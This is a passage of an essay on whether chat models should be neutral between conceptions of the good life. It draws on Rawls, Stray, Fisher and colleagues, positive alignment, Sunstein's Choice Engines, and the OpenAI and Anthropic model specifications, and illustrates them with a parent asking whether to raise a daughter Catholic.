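An adviser like Lang's, which helps people become who they hope to be, needs some idea of which changes are improvements. Liberal neutrality is the principle that institutions should not favour one reasonable conception of the good life over others. For chat models, the most defensible version requires designers to justify the rules and defaults they set for everybody with reasons that people of different faiths and outlooks could accept. It doesn't require every reply to be balanced, and a neutral model can still help a Catholic user think a problem through as a Catholic. Whether the principle binds private companies is less clear, and depends largely on how easily people can switch to a different model.

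Perfectionism, the opposing position, is the view that institutions may promote some ways of life because they are better. A perfectionist government might fund opera because it considers opera more worthwhile than television, while a neutral government would need another reason, such as creating jobs.

### Reasons that everybody could accept

In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, the American philosopher John Rawls (1997) gives the best-known argument for neutrality. In a free society, people normally come to hold conflicting but reasonable views about religion, philosophy and morality, a condition Rawls calls reasonable pluralism. A comprehensive doctrine is a broad view of this kind about how to live, such as Catholicism or a secular philosophy that values individual autonomy above everything else.

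Rawls argues that, on basic political questions, citizens owe one another reasons that don't depend on doctrines others reject. Under his criterion of reciprocity, people who propose terms of cooperation must think it at least reasonable for others to accept those terms as free and equal citizens, and not because of manipulation or a weaker social position.

Secular reasons don't automatically pass this test. Rawls treats secular moral philosophies the same way as religious ones, so "children should choose their own beliefs because autonomy is the highest good" is no more neutral than an argument from scripture. Zhang and colleagues found that almost all of the chat models' English answers leaned toward secular values. A designer who shares those values could easily mistake them for neutrality.

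Rawls also holds that separate justifications for each group don't add up to a public justification. A company couldn't justify its rules by telling religious users that they protect faith and telling atheists that they discourage it. But this restriction applies only to how shared rules are justified, so replies made under those rules can differ. Rawls also describes reasoning from conjecture, in which one person argues from another's beliefs without claiming to share them. He had arguments for toleration in mind, but a model does something similar when it helps a Catholic apply Catholic teaching.

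### One request, three kinds of neutrality

Suppose a parent asks a model, "My husband and I grew up Catholic, but we rarely go to Mass now. Should we raise our daughter in the faith?" Political philosophers distinguish neutrality of justification, of aim and of effect, and the model's reply can be neutral in one of these ways without being neutral in the others.

| Neutrality of | What it requires here | How a model could fail |
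|---|---|---|
| Justification | The reason for the designers' rule doesn't assume that any view of religion is correct | The designers have it recommend waiting because they think religious upbringing is indoctrination |
| Aim | The designers don't intend to make families more or less religious | The designers want it to bring lapsed Catholics back to church |
| Effect | Conversations with the model leave religious and secular upbringings equally common as before | Fewer couples choose a religious upbringing after reading its replies |

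Training can have a neutral justification even when its aim is not neutral. If a developer believed that families quarrel less when children keep their parents' religion, it might train the model to encourage users to keep theirs. The aim would favour religion, but an atheist could accept the justification, which is that families would quarrel less.

Neutrality of effect is much harder to achieve. Suppose 1,000 couples ask the question, and 600 of them would have chosen a Catholic upbringing without the model. After reading a fair account of both sides, 560 choose it. The designers could bring the number back to 600 only by having the model argue for the faith, which would make their aim partisan. The baseline of 600 is also debatable, because without the model some couples would have asked a priest and others an internet forum.

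Rawls doesn't demand equal effects, and asks how believers can support a free society even if their faith declines under it. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, gives a more practical objection to demanding them. Stray describes an experiment from early 2024 in which conversations with several language models made people of all political leanings more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. Training a model to avoid any such effect, by penalising every shift in voting intentions, would reward it for hiding facts, or even lying, whenever the truth might change somebody's mind. A shift in opinion could come from good arguments or from omissions, so it doesn't prove bias.

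Neutrality of aim has a different weakness, since outsiders can't see what designers intend. Designers can also misstate their reasons, but outsiders can still judge whether users with different values could accept a published reason. This makes neutrality of justification the most useful of the three for assessing a company's rules.

### Does a principle for states bind a company?

Rawls meant public reason to govern judges, officials and candidates for office when they deal with basic political questions. It doesn't apply to churches, universities or media of any kind. On this view, a Catholic publisher may offer a Catholic chatbot, and a large technology company may also give its model a philosophy.

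In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) say that the arguments about whether neutrality is possible and desirable for states also apply to AI developers, though they note that companies have free speech rights. Together, these points support neutrality as a good policy for a company, which is a weaker claim than that the company has a duty to be neutral.

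One reason to hold states to a stricter standard is that people can't easily leave them. Rawls describes political society as something we enter only by birth and leave only by death, and its laws are coercive. A chatbot user, by contrast, can cancel a subscription at any time. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) relies on a similar argument when it gives businesses broad freedom to restrict what the model does in their products, on the assumption that businesses that restrict users too much will lose out to competitors in an open market.

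But switching helps only if the alternatives differ. In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, all ten models they could place on the cultural map fell in its self-expression half, so a user who dislikes that leaning might find the same leaning in another company's model. Many people also use whichever model their employer or school has bought. Others have spent months telling one assistant about their family and would have to start again if they switched. A user who doesn't notice a bias has no reason to leave.

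The case for neutrality also depends on how many people a model reaches. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, estimate that more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month. OpenAI expects AI to become a foundation of society comparable to basic internet infrastructure, and gives this as a reason to impose few unchangeable rules. One firm's default may therefore reach more people than most governments' policies do, although the firm can't fine or imprison anyone as a state can. The case for neutrality also gets stronger as users find it harder to leave.

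A market full of models with different values would weaken that case. But the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, warns that people might choose AI systems that reinforce their politics, which could increase polarisation. It recommends that each system stay neutral between lawful views about values while remaining accurate about facts.

### Looking for principles that people can share

The philosopher Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), argues that designers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs would endorse on reflection. In his view, designers don't need to discover the true morality and build it into their systems. He considers three ways of finding fair principles, and we can apply all three to the question about the daughter.

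The first approach is to look for values that different doctrines share, with human rights as the main candidate. International human rights law protects parents' freedom to educate their children in line with their own convictions and recognises a child's freedom of religion. Together, these rights support leaving the decision to the parents while mentioning that the daughter may later disagree.

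The second uses Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing what position they will hold. A designer who might turn out to be a devout grandmother, an atheist father or the daughter would be unlikely to choose a rule that pushed every family toward one answer.

The third is to combine people's views by voting or a similar procedure. OpenAI partly did this with its survey of more than 1,000 people, reasoning that no single company or person should decide a model's ideal behaviour for all its users. But OpenAI still decided which of the respondents' disagreements should change its rules.

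LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, objects to treating such choices as a design problem with a final solution. A system can have a well-specified goal and be open to inspection, yet serve one group at the expense of another. It often affects people it doesn't answer to, such as the daughter, who never sees the conversation. LaCroix concludes that institutions must keep managing these conflicts and give affected people ways to contest decisions.

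Agreement on principles also leaves much of the wording of a model's reply undecided. A bishop and a humanist might agree that parents should decide, but disagree about whether the reply should begin with the comfort of belonging to a parish or with the child's future doubts.

### Maximum equal approval

Stray proposes that, when a question is controversial, a model should by default give the answer that as many people as possible on each side consider fair to their view, with the same percentage approving on every side. Stray calls this maximum equal approval. Survey respondents would judge only whether the answer fairly represents their view among others, not whether it is the answer they want.

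The percentages in this table are invented.

| Reply to the parent | Religious people who approve | Secular people who approve |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, a faith will give her roots" | 85% | 20% |
| "Wait until she can choose for herself" | 25% | 80% |
| "I can't discuss religion" | 15% | 15% |
| A short summary of each side | 60% | 60% |
| A fuller account of each side | 74% | 66% |

The first two replies each please only one side. The refusal gets equal approval from both sides, but hardly anyone likes it. If approval must be strictly equal, the short summary wins at 60%, although both sides prefer the fuller account. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach at once, which would favour the fuller account because at least 66% of each side approves of it. This second version of the goal is better, because a rule that makes both sides less satisfied for the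 sake of equality is hard to defend to either.

The result depends on how the surveyors define the groups. Suppose half the religious group is strictly observant and half is not, and the fuller account gets 54% approval from the first half and 94% from the second. The average is still 74%, but if the halves count as separate groups, the lowest approval is now 54%. If the short summary gets 60% from every group, it becomes the better answer. Splitting a group into halves that approve at the same rate changes nothing. This is an advantage over giving each group an equal share of the answers, where splitting vegans into two groups increased their share.

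Stray suggests training a model to predict each side's approval and using its predictions to guide the answers, much as a reward model guides RLHF. This would preserve disagreement that an ordinary reward model pools into one score. As an illustration, Stray had a small Llama model write three answers to the question of whether the war in Gaza is a genocide: one leaning toward no, one leaning toward yes, and one giving arguments on both sides. Stray expected the third to do best but did not survey anyone, and suggested that even the best possible answer might get only 20% approval from each side. People with strong views tend to see balanced coverage as biased against them.

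An answer that both sides approve of may also be inaccurate. Stray argues that people who care about evidence will reject answers that leave it out, so a widely approved answer should also be fairly rigorous. This argument holds if both sides care about the same evidence. If one side's position rests on a false belief, its members may approve only of answers that treat the belief as plausible.

The test also measures whether an answer is fair to each camp, not whether it helps the person asking. The couple may already know the case for each side and want to work out what they believe. A few questions about what they miss and what they don't would help them more than an essay that every camp approved of equally.

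### Approximations to neutrality

Fisher and colleagues argue that political neutrality is impossible, partly because the ideal favours certain values, such as tolerance and civility. A moderate position is still a position, and saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can fully verify a designer's intentions or predict the consequences of an answer. Training data and human raters introduce further bias, and a model that is neutral on average can still be biased in a particular reply.

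These are good objections to the idea of a model with no values at all. They count for less against neutrality of justification, because Rawls openly relies on political values such as equal liberty and asks only that people with different doctrines could accept them. Fisher and colleagues themselves go on to recommend approximations, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". (Raz was a leading perfectionist, so the remark didn't commit him to pursuing it.)

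They describe eight techniques and judge whether each provides usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control. The examples in the table are invented.

| Technique | How a model or company might use it here | What it fails to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Decline to discuss religion | Usefulness, user control |
| Avoidance | Explain what baptism involves without discussing whether to do it | Clarity, user control |
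| Reasonable pluralism | Set out all the reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | Give an opinion and label its leaning | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | Give every couple the same kind of answer, whatever the model knows about them | User control |
| Reflective neutrality | Give each couple a model that shares their leaning | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | Publish the model's overall leaning | Safety, fairness |
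| Neutrality through diversity | Let couples choose among models with different leanings | Safety, clarity |

No technique provides all five properties. Uniform neutrality comes closest, lacking only user control, while reflective neutrality provides user control but lacks safety and fairness. A developer choosing between one norm and adaptation faces much the same trade-off. However, the ratings are the researchers' yes-or-no judgements, so they don't show how large each loss is. Uniform neutrality's rating as fair is also debatable, since the same answer can be clear to one user and useless to another.

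Each technique has drawbacks. Fisher and colleagues point out that refusing political questions could stop members of a minority from learning their rights, and that refusing more often on one side would create its own bias. Avoidance can mislead. If a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools, a reply that gives only the current share may look like an endorsement of it. Reasonable pluralism, like Overton pluralism, can produce long replies and false balance.

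A developer can combine techniques with a fixed decision tree, under which the model might answer "Where can I vote?" directly but give several views on a contested policy. Users can inspect the tree and predict its results. Fisher and colleagues warn that it is also rigid and that its designers build their own biases into it.

### An even-handed manner is a norm too

A balanced answer suits people who like to weigh options, but it suits others badly. A devout parent may feel that a list of pros and cons treats faith like a choice of school, and someone who struggles with long replies may stop reading before reaching the other side of the argument. Fisher and colleagues also note that people tend to prefer models that reinforce their own views, so some will see a balanced answer as a refusal to help.

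Some evidence suggests that many users value neutrality. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports a study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in models' answers on contentious topics. Developers could prompt many of the models to take a more neutral stance, and more users trusted the models when they did. But higher average trust doesn't show that neutral answers help all users equally.

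The best reply to this objection is to make even-handedness a default that users can change. If the couple say they have decided on a Catholic upbringing and want help explaining confession to a seven-year-old, the model should help without reopening the decision. Neutrality between users also requires it to help an atheist couple explain their disbelief just as well. In-context steerability is therefore part of neutrality, because a model that helps one couple better than the other is favouring one way of life, even if its default answers are balanced. This only partly answers the objection, since the people whom the default suits least still have to ask for something else.

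Neutrality also needs a limit, because no model can treat every view equally. Writers disagree about where that limit should be.

- For Rawls, a reasonable doctrine accepts constitutional democracy and equal basic liberties, including freedom of religion.
- For Sorensen and colleagues, a reasonable answer has suggestive evidence behind it or the agreement of a significant part of the population.
- For Stray, a view deserves representation if many people hold it, or perhaps if it has consequences for many people.

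These tests can give opposite results. If a third of a population believed that women should not vote, that view would fail Rawls's test but pass both of the others. The views of a tiny pacifist sect would pass Rawls's test, but a model that chose views by how many people hold them might never mention them. Stray thinks that constant hedging about the earth's shape would be tiresome, but even there doesn't rule out presenting the best arguments on both sides if somebody asks.

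A model may need more than one of these lines. Rawls's test suits the choice of rules for everybody, because it protects people whom a majority might exclude. Headcounts are more useful for describing what people think, as when a student asks what positions exist on a question. A model also needs evidence to decide factual matters, because neither method tests whether a view is true. It can still mention a view that fails Rawls's test. Rawls holds that the same principles of justice determine how far a society should tolerate both reasonable and unreasonable doctrines.

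### Should a model help people live well?

Laukkonen and colleagues, whose team includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that AI developers concentrate too much on preventing harm. They compare this with psychology's long focus on illness, through which researchers learned a great deal about disorders but not what a good life is. They propose "positive alignment", which would add the goal of supporting human and ecological flourishing. Research on human flourishing covers health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships.

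This sounds perfectionist, and Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge the danger of paternalism. A model with a hidden view of the good life could push everyone toward a narrow set of values in a way that looks like kindness. In response, they distinguish "consented guidance", where users authorise a system to help them act on their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", where somebody else sets the goals. Users who want a system that simply follows instructions should be able to have one.

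A liberal can accept guidance of the first kind. If the couple ask for help getting back to weekly Mass, a model that encourages them on Sunday morning serves their conception of a good life. A user who has chosen nothing is a harder case, because the developer must still decide how the model treats that person. Even a broad list of what makes life go well isn't neutral once a model has to rank its items, because people rank them differently. A hermit may give up close relationships for meaning, and an ambitious surgeon may give up rest and life satisfaction.

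In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) defends another form of guidance, "Choice Engines", which are AI systems that help people choose by correcting for missing information and behavioural biases, with the law authorising or requiring their use. Sunstein argues that these systems can preserve autonomy and respect dignity because people remain free to choose otherwise, and that personalisation lets the systems respect the different things people care about. Self-interested or badly informed designers could exploit the same biases, so Sunstein wants legal safeguards against deception and manipulation.

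Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* gives the example of someone who eats sensibly all day but loses control at ten in the evening. The engine does nothing until then, when it rearranges the menu without removing anything. The essay objects that keeping every option open doesn't protect self-rule. Following John Stuart Mill, it argues that people develop judgement by making choices, so someone who accepts an engine's advice for years may lose the ability to evaluate it. It cites a study in which school students using ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work but 17% lower in a later exam without it. The study shows a loss of learning in one school subject. It doesn't establish whether people also get worse at deciding how to live, though that is a reasonable worry.

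The essay's other objection is stronger. A Choice Engine steers people toward what they would choose if they were well informed and free of bias, so it has to classify some of their wishes as biases. Suppose the mother says, "I just want her to have what I had." An engine could treat this as nostalgia and correct for it, or as loyalty to a tradition and follow it. Cosmos Institute points out that the system makes this decision and the user may experience the result as self-knowledge. An engine that let the user decide which wishes were biases would be more neutral but would correct fewer mistakes.

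Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that the problem starts with how developers represent what people want. A preference shows that someone ranks A above B but not why, so choosing career over family looks the same whether the reason is ambition or social pressure. They say RLHF and DPO are among the methods with this weakness. Correcting preferences for bias or missing information requires an outside standard, because the preferences themselves don't show which conditions distort them.

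Edelman and colleagues also criticise written rules such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitutional methods, because text can contain slogans as easily as values and gives a model little structure for reasoning about new cases. They propose "thick models of value", which record how values relate to one another and what justifies them. Such a model might record that the mother cares about Mass because it kept three generations of her family together. A system using it could then suggest other ways to keep the family close if she decided against baptism, which it could not do from a bare ranking of "Catholic" above "not Catholic".

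Edelman and colleagues say their approach imposes no single vision of flourishing. They compare it to grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence but not what people say. The comparison is only partly convincing, because their models are meant to separate values such as love and responsibility from tastes, fads and addictions, and people disagree about which is which. One person may see constant gaming as an addiction, while another sees it as a vocation. Edelman and colleagues suggest relying on what most people would recognise as a legitimate value, but this brings back the majority's standard, now for deciding what counts as a value. Their approach is also still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

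### OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules

Neutrality of justification would suggest having a few fixed rules and many adjustable ones, and OpenAI's rules come closest to that structure. The October 2025 version has five levels of authority.

| Level | Who can change it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody in a conversation | No help with weapons of mass destruction |
| System | OpenAI | Rules that vary with a user's age |
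| Developer | Businesses building on the model | Limits on what a company's chatbot discusses |
| User | Users or businesses, by explicit instruction | An objective point of view |
| Guideline | The context, without an instruction | No swearing, unless the user asks for a realistic pirate |

OpenAI says it puts as many instructions as possible at the lowest level to avoid being paternalistic. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules in the February 2025 version, where taking an objective point of view and presenting perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion were both user-level rules. No topic was off limits in that version, except under the safety rules.

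The level matters to the couple because a mention of Mass would not by itself entitle the model to drop its objective stance, while an instruction to "answer as a priest would" should. OpenAI also says that personalisation and localisation in ChatGPT must not override anything above the guideline level, except to comply with the law. If the objective stance is still a user-level rule, a version of ChatGPT for a mostly Catholic country should not start favouring Catholic answers.

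Some fixed rules are harder to reconcile with neutrality. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a root-level section, added in October 2025, that supports people's connections to the wider world and discourages emotional reliance on the assistant. A person who prefers a machine's company to other people's can't switch this rule off. OpenAI could justify it as protection against a product that profits from dependence, which would be a neutral reason, or on the grounds that human relationships are better, which would be a perfectionist one. The rule might be wise in either case.

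According to OpenAI, the Model Spec's update of 18 August 2026 clarified how models should relate to teenagers and handle false premises, and added a section on being clear about their abilities and limits. OpenAI mentions no change to the treatment of contested questions in its summary of the update.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a short list of hard constraints, such as never helping to create weapons that could cause mass casualties, and leaves most other conduct to the model's judgement. It compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant who serves people across deep divides. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. It should also be able to make the strongest case for a position in words that people who hold it would recognise, an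 ability close to what Stray's survey would measure. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so even if some people dislike the answer.

A business can change the default of balance, for example in an app for practising one-sided debate. Under the constitution, Claude should also act in ways that a very wide range of people could reasonably accept, a standard that resembles Rawls's criterion of reciprocity, and be wary of flattening the world's diversity. Both companies treat balance on contested questions as a starting point and keep their firmest rules mainly for serious harm. OpenAI specifies more precisely who can change what, which makes its rules easier to check. Anthropic relies more on judgement, which can fit unusual cases better but is harder for outsiders to predict.

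### A government's definition of neutrality

President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which includes accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, under which developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on the order and told agencies to update their purchasing policies by March 2026.

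The order applies to what agencies buy, so it doesn't directly regulate the models that companies offer the public, though companies may still find it cheaper to train one model for both markets. The order also concerns a state, and the principle of neutrality applies to states without any argument about market power.

The order mainly requires neutrality of aim, because it forbids judgements that developers build in intentionally. An unintended leaning, such as one inherited from pretraining data, would not clearly break that rule, and agencies would find intentions hard to prove. The order eases this problem by letting companies meet part of the requirement by disclosing, for example, their system prompts or specifications. This is close to what Fisher and colleagues call system transparency, which they judge provides clarity but not fairness.

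The order's reasons are less neutral than its rule. It describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma and takes its examples of bias from one side of American politics. A supporter of those policies could accept a ban on hidden partisan judgements but hardly that justification.
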